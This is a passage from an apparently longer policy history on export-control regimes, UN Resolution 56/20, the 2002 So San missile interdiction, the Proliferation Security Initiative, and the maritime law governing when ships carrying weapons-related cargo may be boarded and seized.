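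The group's members have a good case on the text, but a weaker one on the 1992 promise. They never said who would decide whether a party was complying fully, so each supplier went on deciding for itself. The convention offered another way to settle such doubts by letting any party demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another. No party asked for one in the convention's first five years, although the United States publicly accused Iran of keeping a chemical weapons programme. Suppliers could reply that Iraq had shown how little a clean inspection record proves, but inspectors there before 1991 had visited only declared sites, and a challenge inspection can go to an undeclared one.

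### India's case for universal guidelines

India took the complaint to the General Assembly and widened it to all the regimes. The Assembly was already familiar with the idea of common rules for technology transfers. Its *The role of science and technology in the context of international security* (1993) took note of a working group on the subject in the UN Disarmament Commission, to which every member state belongs. The commission never agreed on guidelines, and India kept sponsoring resolutions that called for them.

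T. P. Seetharam, an Indian diplomat, presented the 2001 draft to the First Committee, where the Assembly debates disarmament. It had 31 co-sponsors, including Iran, Singapore and Pakistan. In *Introduction of the Resolution “Role of Science and Technology”*, Seetharam (2001) called the regimes "exclusive groupings" whose members traded technology among themselves while denying it to others. He said suppliers had set them up, supposedly for a limited time, when no global agreement dealt with proliferation. He argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention had since offered a lawful way to regulate transfers, and that the surviving regimes divided the convention's parties into two classes. Negotiations on a protocol to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention might have produced another lawful way to regulate transfers, but they had stopped that summer after the United States withdrew.

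His history fits the Australia Group best. The nuclear suppliers, by contrast, organised after the Non-Proliferation Treaty was in force, and India had rejected that treaty as discriminatory. India was therefore asking for universal rules while staying out of the most widely accepted treaty in the field. It consistently objected to any system that let five states keep nuclear weapons. It also had a self-interested reason, because the 1992 safeguards rule had cut it off from most nuclear suppliers.

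### Resolution 56/20 and the suppliers' reply

The Assembly adopted the text as Resolution 56/20 on 29 November 2001, by 92 votes to 46 with 17 abstentions. In the preamble, it expressed concern about the spread of "ad hoc and exclusive export control regimes and arrangements", which it said tended to impede the development of poorer countries. Its main request in the operative paragraphs, as summarised in the UN General Assembly's *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2001), was for all interested states to negotiate "universally acceptable, non-discriminatory guidelines" for transfers of dual-use goods and of high technology with military applications. It set no deadline or forum for the negotiations, and did not ask anyone to dissolve a regime or stop licensing exports.

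If "universally acceptable" meant acceptable to every government, any of the UN's 189 members could have rejected the guidelines, and the new system would have had far more vetoes than Wassenaar. "Non-discriminatory" could mean that exporters must apply the same criteria to every buyer, which the nuclear suppliers say they already do. It could also mean that exporters must treat all treaty parties in good standing alike. In that case, German officials could not use secret intelligence about one buyer as grounds for refusing the milling machine.

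The sponsors accepted that guidelines should take account of international peace and security. They also wanted the guidelines to respect states' "legitimate defence requirements" while ensuring access to technology for peaceful purposes. The reference to defence went further than the peaceful-uses clauses of the three weapons treaties, because a government could invoke its defence needs to claim technology for conventional weapons.

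NATO and EU states voted against the resolution because they saw it as hostile to the regimes, according to the *UN First Committee Report* (2001) by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group whose analyst attended the debates. They had also objected that the 1998 version gave states too broad a justification for seeking high-technology weapons, the institute reported at the time. The opponents had put forward a rival resolution in some earlier years, but the institute noted that they did not in 2000.

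Most non-aligned states and China voted in favour. Argentina, Brazil, Japan, Russia, South Africa and South Korea abstained in the First Committee. All six already belonged to at least two of the four regimes, while China belonged to none. Some of the 1998 abstainers, including Argentina, had complained that the draft gave the regimes no credit for making cooperation easier. Exporters disagreed about how to answer the criticism, but few regime members were willing to endorse it.

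Support for India's resolution did not grow between 1998 and 2000. The Assembly adopted the 1998 text by 99 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and the 2000 text by 97 to 46, with 21 abstentions. Slightly fewer states took part in 2000, and the share in favour, counting abstentions in the total, stayed at about 59 per cent.

In a debate on missiles at the same session, Iran sponsored a resolution on a UN panel of experts, and Pakistan called for a global missile treaty and criticised "unilateral and discriminatory measures" against peaceful missile technology. According to the Acronym Institute, the United States replied that regional efforts had achieved more than "vague and broad" approaches. The EU said that the panel was not the place for negotiations and promoted a code of conduct that the missile regime had drafted. Ninety-three states subscribed to a version of that code when it was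 launched at The Hague in November 2002. The code was open to every state, but it asked only for restraint and openness about missile programmes and did not change the regime's export controls.

The Assembly agreed more easily on national controls, which did not require suppliers to share control of their lists with buyers. In 2002 the Netherlands sponsored a resolution on national legislation for transfers of arms and dual-use goods. No state voted against it, according to voting records kept by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group.

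India later joined three of the regimes it had criticised, and an Indian ambassador chaired Wassenaar's annual meeting in 2023. The UN General Assembly's *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2020) records that a resolution with the same title as 56/20 passed without a vote in 2020. India abstained on China's peaceful-uses text in the First Committee in 2024, according to the Permanent Mission of India's *India’s Explanations of Vote* (2024).

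## The Proliferation Security Initiative is founded without a UN mandate, 2002–2003

Export licensing works only if the seller's government is willing to refuse a sale. North Korea belonged to none of the four regimes, and its government sold Scud missiles abroad for foreign currency it needed. In December 2002 the United States and Spain intercepted a shipment of these missiles at sea, but Washington let it go. Within six months the United States announced a new group of states that would stop such shipments in transit.

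### The *So San*

American intelligence began tracking the *So San*, a freighter registered in Cambodia, shortly after it left the North Korean port of Nampo. US officials believed it was carrying missiles to the Middle East and apparently feared that the cargo would end up in Iraq. When the ship approached waters patrolled by a multinational naval force under Spanish command, they asked Spain to stop it.

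The Spanish frigate *Navarra* intercepted the freighter near the island of Socotra at dawn on 9 December. The Mail & Guardian's *A full-blown diplomatic farce* (2002) describes how the Spanish crew fired into the water ahead of the ship, each burst closer than the last, but the captain kept going at full speed. Snipers then shot through the cables on the freighter's mast so that a helicopter could hover over the deck and lower seven armed men.

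The captain insisted that he was carrying only cement, but the Spaniards found 15 complete Scud missiles and 15 conventional warheads under thousands of cement sacks. They also found 23 containers of nitric acid for the missiles' fuel and 85 barrels of chemicals they could not identify, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *A new doctrine and a Scud bust*.

The ship flew no flag, and its name and signs of nationality were obscured, as Kerr reported in *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles*. A warship may board a vessel that shows no nationality, so Spain had legal grounds to search it.

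Yemen protested on 11 December that the missiles belonged to its army and were for defence. Vice President Dick Cheney telephoned Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, and at first tried to persuade him to give up the missiles, according to the Yemen Times' *A week of high drama ends; missiles in Yemen They're ours!* (2002). Saleh promised not to pass them to Iraq or to terrorists. After Cheney consulted President Bush, the Americans told Saleh he could have the cargo.

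The United States released the ship that day, two days after the boarding. Hours earlier, Spain's defence minister had publicly praised the operation as "brilliant". The missiles reached Yemen on 14 December. North Korea called the boarding "unpardonable piracy".

### Law or politics

In the White House's *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer* (2002), the president's spokesman explained the release by saying that the United States had authority to stop and search the ship but no clear authority to seize the missiles. The Carnegie Endowment (2002) noted the same day that no treaty banned missile sales and that many countries, including the United States, made them. Neither the seller nor the buyer belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime, so it did not bind them. When a reporter asked what good the regime was, Fleischer said that the international rules on missiles might need another look.

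Yemen had promised Washington in 2001, and again in August 2002, to stop buying North Korean missiles. It now said this shipment came under older contracts. Even if Yemen had broken its promise, the United States would have had grounds for a diplomatic complaint but no right to seize the cargo.

John Bolton, then the under secretary of state for arms control, later rejected the legal explanation. *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Belcher 2011) reports his view that seizing the missiles would have been lawful because the ship had violated its obligations as a commercial vessel. He said the administration let them go because it valued Yemen's help against terrorism. Al-Bab's *The 'So San' affair* reports that several experts consulted by the Washington Post also doubted the official account, and suggested that the cargo would almost certainly have been lost on a technicality if the buyer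 had been Iran.

Iran is a good test case because it was under no Security Council arms embargo in 2002. The Council had banned arms sales to Iraq, so the law would have been different for a cargo going there. If the United States would have kept missiles bound for Iran, then the law was not the deciding reason it released the ones bound for Yemen.

Fleischer came close to conceding this when a reporter reminded him that the United States had turned back Soviet ships during the Cuban missile crisis. He answered that Yemen was a partner, and that missiles bound for a "rogue" regime would have been a different matter. In July 2003 Washington sanctioned the North Korean company that had sold the missiles but spared Yemen, partly because Yemen was cooperating against terrorism (AFP, *US slaps sanctions on North Korea over Yemen missile sale*, 2003). The legal doubt was probably genuine, but American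 officials had little reason to test it against a government whose help they wanted.

### The review in Washington

The administration had already chosen interdiction as policy. Its National Strategy to Combat Weapons of Mass Destruction, published the day after the boarding, listed it among the tools the United States would use. Officials learned from the *So San* case that they had no agreed way to carry it out.

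Officials from several agencies then discussed how to handle such cases better. They decided to work with the powers that governments already had and not to seek new international authority. Belcher, who interviewed former officials, describes the alternatives. (She misdates the boarding to November and counts twelve missiles, but her account of the later negotiations is detailed.)

One alternative was to stop ships on the high seas without the flag state's permission and hope that other governments would eventually accept the practice as law. Bolton apparently favoured this, but other states might have accused the United States of acts of war. Another was to write a new treaty or amend an old one, such as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which sets out when one state may stop another's ships. Governments had taken decades to negotiate that convention, and changing one article could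 have reopened others. The United States had never ratified it, so it had little influence over any amendment.

Existing powers looked more useful when officials considered interdictions other than boardings at sea. In Arms Control Today's *Interview With John Bolton* (November 2003), Bolton predicted that most interdictions would take place on national territory, where governments have the most authority. A customs service can open a suspicious container in its own port without asking a foreign government or the UN. The administration therefore wanted to persuade other governments to use such powers more often.

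Secrecy mattered both before and after an interdiction. A warning could ruin an operation, and Fleischer had told reporters that it would have made no sense to telephone the suspected traffickers before boarding the *So San*. Bolton said that some interdictions had taken place since the initiative began, but he refused to say how many because disclosure might harm the wider effort more than it helped. He expected much of the work to go through intelligence and police channels. Asking the Security Council for permission to stop a particular ship would probably have meant sharing some of that intelligence with all fifteen members.

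### Choosing the founders

Belcher reports that American officials approached Britain and Australia first. Both had supported the United States in Iraq, and the Americans expected them to recruit more states in Europe and the Asia-Pacific. They then invited eight other democracies: France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Spain.

Belcher describes the ten as like-minded, although France and Germany had opposed the Iraq war. Their inclusion would make it harder for critics to dismiss the initiative as the Iraq coalition under another name. With France, three of the founders were permanent members of the Security Council.

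American officials deliberately left Russia and China out of the initiative at first. They were frustrated that cooperation with Moscow on nuclear terrorism had stalled. They doubted that China would agree to the terms or keep to them, and the failed search of a Chinese ship in 1993 had strained relations. Bolton put a strong statement ahead of wide support.

The eleven founders of the Proliferation Security Initiative finished their text before presenting it to Russia and China as settled. Russia endorsed it in May 2004, too late to weaken it. The founders of the Wassenaar Arrangement, by contrast, had admitted Russia before they settled the rules, which gave it a veto over them.

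### From Krakow to Paris

President Bush announced the initiative in Krakow on 31 May 2003. He said the United States and several close allies were working on agreements to search suspicious ships and aircraft and confiscate any illegal weapons or missile technology. Nobody had yet written the rules, and Bolton recalled having to "flesh out the two sentences" in the speech. Belcher says the initiative was a "bluff" at first, since the administration hoped the announcement alone would deter traffickers.

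Officials from the eleven states met in Madrid on 12 June, in Brisbane on 9 and 10 July, and in Paris on 3 and 4 September. In Madrid they agreed not to draw up new definitions of the goods to be stopped, since the supplier groups already had control lists. In Brisbane they named North Korea and Iran as states of particular concern, but after a long debate they left all names out of the final text so that they could act against others too.

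They also argued about the high seas, where Bolton apparently wanted the option of interdicting ships without the flag state's consent. Many of the partners and some American officials strongly opposed any agreement that went beyond existing law, and they prevailed.

In Paris, France asked for more references to international law and more time to consider the draft. Bolton replied that the text was not binding and that they could easily change it later, although he had no intention of doing so. He reminded the other officials that their heads of government had already accepted the idea. Finally, he said he would announce the principles as they stood and that any state that disagreed could leave, but none did.

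France also recorded its concern in the French chair's press statement, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) Meeting, Paris, September 3-4*. The chair recalled the Security Council's primary responsibility for international peace and security. The White House statement of the same day does not mention the Council.

### What the Statement of Interdiction Principles requires

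The Proliferation Security Initiative (2018) publishes the full text, which is about a page and a half long. In the table below, "suspect cargoes" means the weapons and related goods that the initiative covers, when they are on their way to or from a state or group "of proliferation concern".

| Paragraph | What an endorsing state commits itself to do | What it can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| **I** | Take effective measures, alone or with others, to stop suspect cargoes | Which measures to take and whom to target |
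| **II** | Exchange information quickly, protect other states' secrets, and set aside resources for interdiction | What to share and how much to spend |
| **III** | Review its own laws, strengthen them where necessary, and work to strengthen international law | Whether its laws need changing |
| **IV.1** | Refuse to carry suspect cargoes, and forbid anyone under its jurisdiction to carry them | Very little |
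| **IV.2** | Board and search ships flying its own flag on reasonable suspicion, and seize suspect cargoes | Whether a foreign request shows "good cause" |
| **IV.3** | "Seriously consider" letting other states board its ships and seize suspect cargoes | Whether to consent |
| **IV.4** | Stop or search suspected ships in its coastal waters, and make ships using its ports accept a search | Which action is "appropriate" |
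| **IV.5** | Order suspected aircraft in its airspace to land for inspection, or refuse them passage in advance | Which of the two to do |
| **IV.6** | Inspect suspected ships, aircraft and other transport when traffickers transfer cargoes at its ports or airfields | Whether the suspicion is reasonable |

The most important qualification, at the start of paragraph IV, is that states take all six actions only "to the extent their national legal authorities permit" and in line with their obligations under international law. The introduction to the principles contains a similar clause that also refers to the Security Council.

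Suppose the German milling machine is bound for a secret enrichment plant and the ship carrying it calls at Rotterdam. Dutch officials have promised to inspect the ship if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion. If Dutch law does not let them seize the machine, they can release it without breaking the promise, though under paragraph III the Netherlands should then consider changing the law. On the high seas, they would normally need the flag state's permission to board, and a flag state that has endorsed the principles has promised only to consider the request.

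The principles would not have settled the *So San* case either. Spain had already boarded the ship lawfully, and the text would not have given it a new right to keep the missiles. Even if Cambodia had endorsed the principles, it could have refused a US request to consent to a seizure. The United States could also still have released the cargo to please Yemen.

The phrase "of proliferation concern" gives governments even more discretion. Paragraph I applies it to states and groups that the participants "involved" decide to target for seeking or trading in the banned weapons. No outside body reviews that decision. The principles make no exception for friendly states, but when Arms Control Today asked Bolton about shipments to Israel, India and Pakistan, he replied that some states outside the treaties possessed such weapons "legitimately" and that the initiative was not meant to cover every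 such case.

### "An activity, not an organization"

American officials repeatedly described the initiative as an activity and not an organisation. Bolton (2004), in *An All-Out War on Proliferation*, contrasted such cooperation with "cumbersome treaty-based bureaucracies". The initiative has no budget or formal membership, and each endorsing state decides case by case whether to help. Australia and France, for example, could stop a ship together without asking or telling the other endorsing states.

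The Operational Experts Group does most of the practical planning. It brings together military, legal and intelligence officials from some of the endorsing states (twenty by 2008). They work out whom to call, what evidence to pass on and how to run a search. Belcher found that some of these officials liked the broad wording of the principles because it let them choose their own procedures. Others complained that their political superiors had given them too little guidance, and worried that a boarding might escalate into a wider incident.

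States also rehearse interdictions together. Australia hosted the first exercise off its coast in September 2003, and one former American official said it was designed to send North Korea a strong signal. In October, officials in London simulated the interception of an aircraft. Endorsing states outside the experts' group can join exercises, so a small navy or customs service can get to know its foreign counterparts before a real interdiction.

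The founders considered adding binding agreements on boarding ships but decided that the United States should negotiate these separately with individual flag states. In April 2009 President Obama called for turning the initiative into a "durable international institution". His administration never explained how, and by May 2010 it was calling for a "durable international effort" instead.

### Why the founders did not ask the Security Council

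Distrust of the UN played a part. The initiative took shape just after the United States had invaded Iraq without a new Security Council resolution, and Bolton (2003) defended both decisions in his speech *"Legitimacy" in International Affairs*. He argued that American actions consistent with the US Constitution needed no outside approval, and denied that "only the Security Council can grant the authority we need". The Heritage Foundation's Spring (2004), in *Harnessing the Power of Nations for Arms Control*, praised the initiative for balancing national and international authority.

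But in September 2003 Bush asked the UN Security Council for a resolution requiring states to outlaw trafficking in weapons of mass destruction, and the Council adopted it as Resolution 1540 in April 2004. American officials were willing to use the Council to impose duties on other governments, but did not want to ask its permission to act themselves.

A request for a UN mandate faced a real risk of a veto. According to Belcher, China insisted that Resolution 1540 not mention the initiative, and she expected it to oppose any later UN endorsement. In November 2003 Bolton gave a different reason for not seeking a mandate: the Council usually granted enforcement powers against a particular country over a particular problem, so the founders preferred to wait for such a case. The two reasons are compatible, since a general power to stop ships would have worried China more than a measure against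 one country.

Speed is a better explanation for why the founders avoided a treaty than for why they avoided the Security Council. They agreed on their principles in Paris about three months after the Krakow speech, while a maritime treaty on the same kind of trafficking, adopted in 2005, had only thirteen ratifications by 2011. The Council took about seven months to pass Resolution 1540, longer than the founders took to agree in Paris, but the resolution bound every UN member.

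Some critics suspected that the United States wanted to change customary international law by breaking it. Such law develops when enough states act in a certain way and accept that the law allows or requires it. Shulman, in a monograph on the initiative, argued that it was changing long-held norms about the use of force. The critics' suspicion is plausible as a description of Bolton's aims, since he appeared to support boarding ships without consent. It fits the eleven states' agreement poorly because his partners insisted on staying within existing law. Secret interdictions also do little to create custom, because other governments cannot see them and respond.

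The best explanation combines these motives. Officials did not need the Council to search ships in port, where they expected most searches to take place, and they had little hope of getting its general permission to search ships on the high seas. A refusal would have left them worse off than not asking, because opponents could have cited it against any later boarding.

### Belcher and Valencia on the missing mandate

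Belcher defends the initiative, arguing that a pledge among a few willing states was quicker to negotiate than a treaty and could contain stronger commitments, because it did not have to satisfy reluctant governments. She admits that states can abandon a pledge more easily, but high-level attention partly offset this weakness, since Bush could telephone another leader and remind him of the promise. She credits the initiative with helping to bring about Resolution 1540 and later treaties. However, much of her evidence comes from officials who had worked on it, and the United States was already pursuing the resolution while it built the initiative.

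In *The Proliferation Security Initiative in Perspective* (2006), Mark Valencia, a maritime policy analyst in Hawaii, traced most of the initiative's shortcomings to its improvised, American-led character and its place outside the UN. He expected that bringing it into the UN would loosen American control, make it more legitimate and win almost universal support. In a later essay for the Nautilus Institute (2011), he wrote that the founders had put freedom to act quickly above everything else. The Nautilus Institute's *Put the Proliferation Security Initiative Under the UN* lists the doubts that kept some governments from participating fully, including American double standards and the unclear meaning of "good cause" and "proliferation concern".

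Valencia is right that the terms are vague, and Bolton's answer on Israel, India and Pakistan supports the complaint about double standards. Valencia's remedy is less convincing, because eleven friendly governments could not agree on a list of targets, and the Security Council would have needed wording that China and Russia also accepted. American and Australian officials also told Belcher that at least a few states would leave if the initiative became a formal body.

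She suggested that states tell one another about their interdictions, with sensitive details removed, as the UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea already required governments to do. Endorsing states could then judge whether the initiative was worth their effort. The governments that Valencia hoped to win over would still have had to take the initiative's record on trust.

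## When a ship may lawfully be stopped at sea, since 2003

States that endorsed the Statement of Interdiction Principles gained no new right to stop a ship. Their legal powers depend on where the ship is, which flag it flies and whether its cargo is illegal. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets the basic rules on place and flag, and the United States accepts most of them as customary law even though it never ratified the convention.

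Suppose a freighter flying the flag of the Marshall Islands, a small Pacific state with a very large ship registry, is carrying gas centrifuge rotors. Dutch officials receive a reliable tip about the cargo. The buyer's country is not currently under UN sanctions.

| Where the Dutch meet the freighter | Who may board | Who may seize the rotors | Articles | If the ship has no nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
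| **In port** | Dutch customs | The Netherlands, if the shipment breaks Dutch law | 2 | The same rules apply |
| **Territorial sea** (up to 12 nautical miles from the coast) | Probably nobody without the flag state's consent, if the ship is only passing through | The Netherlands, but only if it had grounds to board and the shipment breaks Dutch law | 17–19, 25, 27 | The Dutch have a stronger case for boarding |
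| **Contiguous zone** (12 to 24 miles) | The Dutch, to enforce customs, tax, immigration or health laws | The Netherlands, for breaches of those laws on its territory or in its territorial sea | 33 | A Dutch warship may also board to check nationality |
| **High seas** | The Marshall Islands, or a state it authorises | The Marshall Islands, or a state it authorises | 92, 110 | Any state's warship may board; governments disagree about seizure |

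### From the quay to the high seas

The Dutch have the most power in port, where the ship is fully under their jurisdiction. If dockers unload the container of rotors to await another vessel, customs officers may have days to find it, and they usually have wider powers over such cargo. If the container stays on board, many states can remove it only when they have reason to think it breaches UN sanctions, according to *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2013), a SIPRI policy paper by Aaron Dunne, a former British customs official. EU law gives the Dutch somewhat more power, since a member state may stop listed goods in transit if they may be meant for a nuclear weapons programme.

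Minor violations can also give officials a reason to search a ship. When a North Korean freighter docked in Taiwan in August 2003, customs officers cited a technical breach of the rules to search it and seized 158 barrels of phosphorus pentasulfide, a chemical with civilian uses that can also help make nerve agents. Jofi Joseph (2004) reported in Arms Control Today that a Pentagon official had compared this approach to stopping a suspect's car for a broken tail light.

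Ships of all states have a right of innocent passage through the territorial sea, which means they may cross it without permission as long as they do not harm the "peace, good order or security" of the coastal state. Article 19 lists twelve activities that make passage non-innocent, including spying and fishing, but carrying weapons or their parts is not among them. Most governments therefore believe that the Dutch could not board the freighter if it were only passing through. Some think that a coastal state may pass a law against such cargo and enforce it there. To defend that view under the general test in Article 19, the Dutch would have to explain how rotors bound for a distant plant endangered the Netherlands. Article 23 also makes the argument harder, because it allows innocent passage by ships carrying nuclear substances if they have the proper documents and take precautions.

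If the freighter is instead heading for Rotterdam, Article 25 lets the Dutch enforce their conditions for entering port before it arrives. If it has just left Rotterdam, Article 27 preserves their power to make arrests and investigate on board.

In the contiguous zone, Article 33 lets a coastal state prevent and punish violations of its customs, tax, immigration and health laws within its territory or territorial sea. It does not mention security. The article would therefore cover a freighter that smuggled the rotors out of Rotterdam, but not one sailing past the Netherlands between two foreign ports, because that ship has not broken Dutch customs law and is not about to.

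Beyond 24 miles, the flag state has almost complete authority over a ship. Article 92, as reprinted by IMOA, a Philippine maritime institute, places a ship on the high seas under the "exclusive jurisdiction" of its flag state unless a treaty expressly provides otherwise. The same rule protects cargo ships passing through the exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 miles from the coast.

Article 110 lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship only if its crew reasonably suspects that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or illegal broadcasting, has no nationality, or really has the same nationality as the warship. Weapons trafficking is not on the list. Joseph pointed out that, under these rules, nobody could lawfully stop a Pakistani ship on the high seas if it was carrying a nuclear warhead to North Korea. Warships and government ships on non-commercial service are completely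 immune from boarding.

The Dutch could still telephone the freighter's owner and ask for it to divert to a friendly port. Dunne considers this nearly always the better course. Sailors may be unable to reach a suspect container in the middle of a stack, let alone open it safely at sea. Few flag states can legally order a diversion, and fewer still could enforce one, so the owner's cooperation may matter more than the government's.

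### A ship without nationality

If the freighter instead flies no flag and its captain can produce no registration papers, a Dutch warship may board it on the high seas under Article 110. Article 92 lets other states treat a ship the same way if it sails under two or more flags and switches between them for convenience.

Officers who board a ship may first check its papers. If suspicion remains, they may examine the ship further, "with all possible consideration". Dunne doubts that this covers a search of the hold, since missiles or rotors reveal little about where a ship is registered. That objection is weaker if the captain hides the papers, because officers may then need to look elsewhere for them. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, Article 110 entitles the ship to compensation for any loss.

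Seizing a stateless ship is more controversial, and the convention does not settle the dispute. The United States and Britain have argued that any state may apply its own law on board because the ship has no government to protect it. Other governments and many lawyers want a further connection, such as a treaty or an effect on the seizing state.

A stateless ship has a weak claim to innocent passage in the territorial sea because Article 17 grants that right to "ships of all States", so the Dutch could board it there with less legal risk. In port, its lack of nationality barely affects their powers over the cargo.

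### Why boarding does not settle who may seize

Permission to board concerns jurisdiction over the ship. To take the rotors, officials also need a law that forbids the shipment and gives them power over the property. So the Spanish boarding of the *So San* could be lawful while the seizure of its missiles remained in doubt.

A government can give one of these permissions and withhold the other. When Denmark ratified the 2005 maritime protocol discussed below, it declared that its consent to a boarding would mean only that Denmark would not complain of a violation of its sovereignty. It added that Danish authorities cannot authorise another state to take legal action on Denmark's behalf. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* reproduces the declaration.

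Carrying the rotors may break no law. No treaty forbids every state to sell them. If the selling and buying states are both outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, are under no sanctions and approve the sale, the cargo can be legal in both countries. If they are parties to the treaty, the sale can still be legal as long as the buyer accepts safeguards. The Marshall Islands could forbid its ships to carry such cargo, but until it does, its consent to a boarding would let the Dutch inspect the cargo, though it might not give them grounds to seize it.

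A rule of international law also may not apply directly to the shipping company. As Dunne stresses, Security Council resolutions bind states, and most states must pass national laws before their officials can enforce a resolution against a firm or a captain. A Dutch officer could have strong evidence of a sanctions breach while the flag state had no law under which to prosecute it.

### Asking a registry for permission

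Article 110 allows boardings that a treaty authorizes. The United States relied on this provision to sign boarding agreements with eleven flag states: Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Belize, Croatia, Cyprus, Liberia, Malta, the Marshall Islands, Mongolia, Panama, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. American negotiators adapted these agreements from ones for catching drug smugglers, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Ship Boarding Agreements*.

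These are treaties between two governments, so the Dutch cannot rely on the American agreement to board the freighter. If the US Navy meets it on the high seas, the U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) sets out the procedure:

1. **Request.** The US Coast Guard contacts the Marshall Islands' maritime administrator. It gives the ship's name and position, its route if known, and the basis for the suspicion. It may ask by telephone but must then confirm the request in writing.
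2. **Acknowledgement.** The administrator must confirm receipt immediately. This starts a four-hour clock.
3. **Answer.** The Marshall Islands checks whether the ship is on its register. It can then send its own officers, authorise the Americans to board, propose a joint boarding or refuse.
4. **Silence.** If no response arrives within four hours, the Americans may board, inspect documents, question those on board and search for evidence.
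5. **Seizure.** If they find the rotors, they need the Marshall Islands' authority to detain the ship and its cargo while they wait for instructions. The Marshall Islands has the first right to seize the rotors and prosecute, but it may let the United States do so.

A failure to answer in time therefore permits a search but does not settle who keeps the rotors. The procedure also has a weakness, because the time limit starts from the acknowledgement, not from the request. An office that failed to acknowledge a request would break its promise but would not trigger the automatic permission.

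The terms of the boarding agreements vary. Under those with Liberia and Panama, silence counts as consent after two hours, the Arms Control Association reported. Croatia promised to answer within four hours, but its silence does not count as consent. The U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Croatia* (2005) forbids boarding without express written authorisation, except where international law otherwise permits it. Croatia must also be satisfied that the American information is reliable. An American ship acting with Croatia's permission must fly the Croatian flag as well as its own.

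Under the U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Cyprus* (2005), the flag state keeps jurisdiction over a detained ship and its cargo unless it consents to another arrangement. The boarding state must report the results of a search within ten days.

The agreements are reciprocal, so the Marshall Islands could in theory ask to board an American merchant ship. In practice the agreements mainly serve the United States, whose navy can reach most of the world's shipping. Dunne found no public record of how many boardings took place under them, and no other government in the initiative's experts' group had signed similar agreements.

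### About half of world tonnage

The U.S. Department of State's *U.S., Marshall Islands Sign Non-Proliferation Shipboarding Agreement* (2004) announced that boarding and search procedures covered more than half of the world's commercial fleet. That total included ships from Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, the only three states with boarding agreements at the time, as well as ships from other partners in the initiative. Endorsing states had promised to "seriously consider" requests to board their ships, which is a much weaker commitment than a four-hour deadline to respond.

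A better estimate counts only the eleven flags with boarding agreements. In the early 2020s, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together held about 45 per cent of world deadweight tonnage, the weight that ships can carry. Malta, the Bahamas and Cyprus held roughly another 10 per cent, and the other five about 1 per cent or less. The total is around 55 per cent, though the shares move by a point or two each year. For example, the Bahamas had the world's third-largest registry when it signed in 2008, according to a State Department briefing reprinted by the New Zealand news site Scoop. Several others have since overtaken it.

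This figure overstates how much suspicious trade the agreements cover, because large tankers and ore carriers account for much of the tonnage, while a few crates of rotors fit on a small coastal freighter. The agreements do not cover ships flying Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean flags. A trafficker who knows about the agreements can choose another registry before the voyage, although Article 92 forbids a ship to change its flag during the voyage unless its owner or registry really changes.

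### The 2005 Protocol

The United States also sought a treaty that any state could join. In 2003 it proposed adding weapons trafficking to a 1988 convention on violence against ships, which governments had written after Palestinian hijackers seized the Italian cruise liner *Achille Lauro*. Joseph doubted in 2004 that other states would accept the American language on dual-use goods, but they accepted a version of it in London in October 2005.

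The protocol requires its parties to treat several kinds of transport by sea as crimes. The text appears in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2005). A person commits an offence by intentionally and unlawfully transporting:

- explosives or radioactive material, knowing that someone will use them to kill, injure or cause serious damage in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government;
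- a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, knowing what it is;
- nuclear material or specially designed nuclear equipment, knowing that it is for a nuclear explosive or for nuclear work outside comprehensive IAEA safeguards;
- other equipment, materials, software or technology that would contribute significantly to such a weapon or its delivery, intending it for that use.

The rotors fall under the third offence if the buyer wants them for a secret enrichment plant. To "transport" them means to arrange or control their movement, so an ordinary deckhand is not liable. A shipping manager who believes the crates contain pump parts is not liable either. Prosecutors would have to prove what the person knew, which is much harder than finding the rotors.

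An exception protects nuclear trade that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows. When the United States ratified in 2015, it said it understood the exception to allow a company to ship uranium without safeguards to one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and to ship nuclear equipment to a country outside the treaty if the equipment is for peaceful use under safeguards. Whether it is a crime to ship a given piece of equipment can therefore depend on its destination.

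Article 8*bis* of the protocol sets out the boarding procedure. A state that suspects an offence asks the flag state to confirm the ship's nationality and then to authorise a boarding. The flag state may agree, send its own officers, join the operation or refuse, and the requesting state may not board without its express authorisation. A party can agree in advance to let others board its ships, either generally or if it fails to respond within four hours of acknowledging a request. A slow reply therefore permits boarding only if the flag state has opted in, though some critics complain that the protocol always allows it. The flag state also keeps the right to decide about seizure and prosecution.

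Both the Netherlands and the Marshall Islands have ratified the protocol, so the Dutch could use this procedure for the freighter. The protocol took almost five years to collect the twelve ratifications it needed, and entered into force in July 2010. By mid-2026 it had 54 parties, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, including the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Panama. Liberia, the Bahamas and Malta have not joined, and neither have China, Russia, India, Iran or North Korea.

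Five of the eleven states that founded the Proliferation Security Initiative are not parties to the protocol, even though it comes closest of any treaty to giving their initiative a legal basis at sea. Australia, Britain and Italy signed it but have not ratified it, and Japan and Poland have not signed.

### What the Security Council gave and withheld

The United States wanted Resolution 1540 to mention interdiction, but Joseph reported that China blocked the reference. The final text calls on states to take "cooperative action" against illicit trafficking, but only in accordance with their own laws and with international law. It therefore gave navies no new right to board ships. Britain's ambassador told the Council during the debate that the draft did not authorise enforcement against other states, and that any such action would need a new decision.

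The resolution obliges states to prevent weapons transfers to terrorists through their own laws, but its clause on cooperation gives them no power over foreign ships. Joseph thought some governments might read the resolution as permission to stop such shipments on the high seas, but this reading is weak. The resolution also does not prohibit one government from selling rotors to another.

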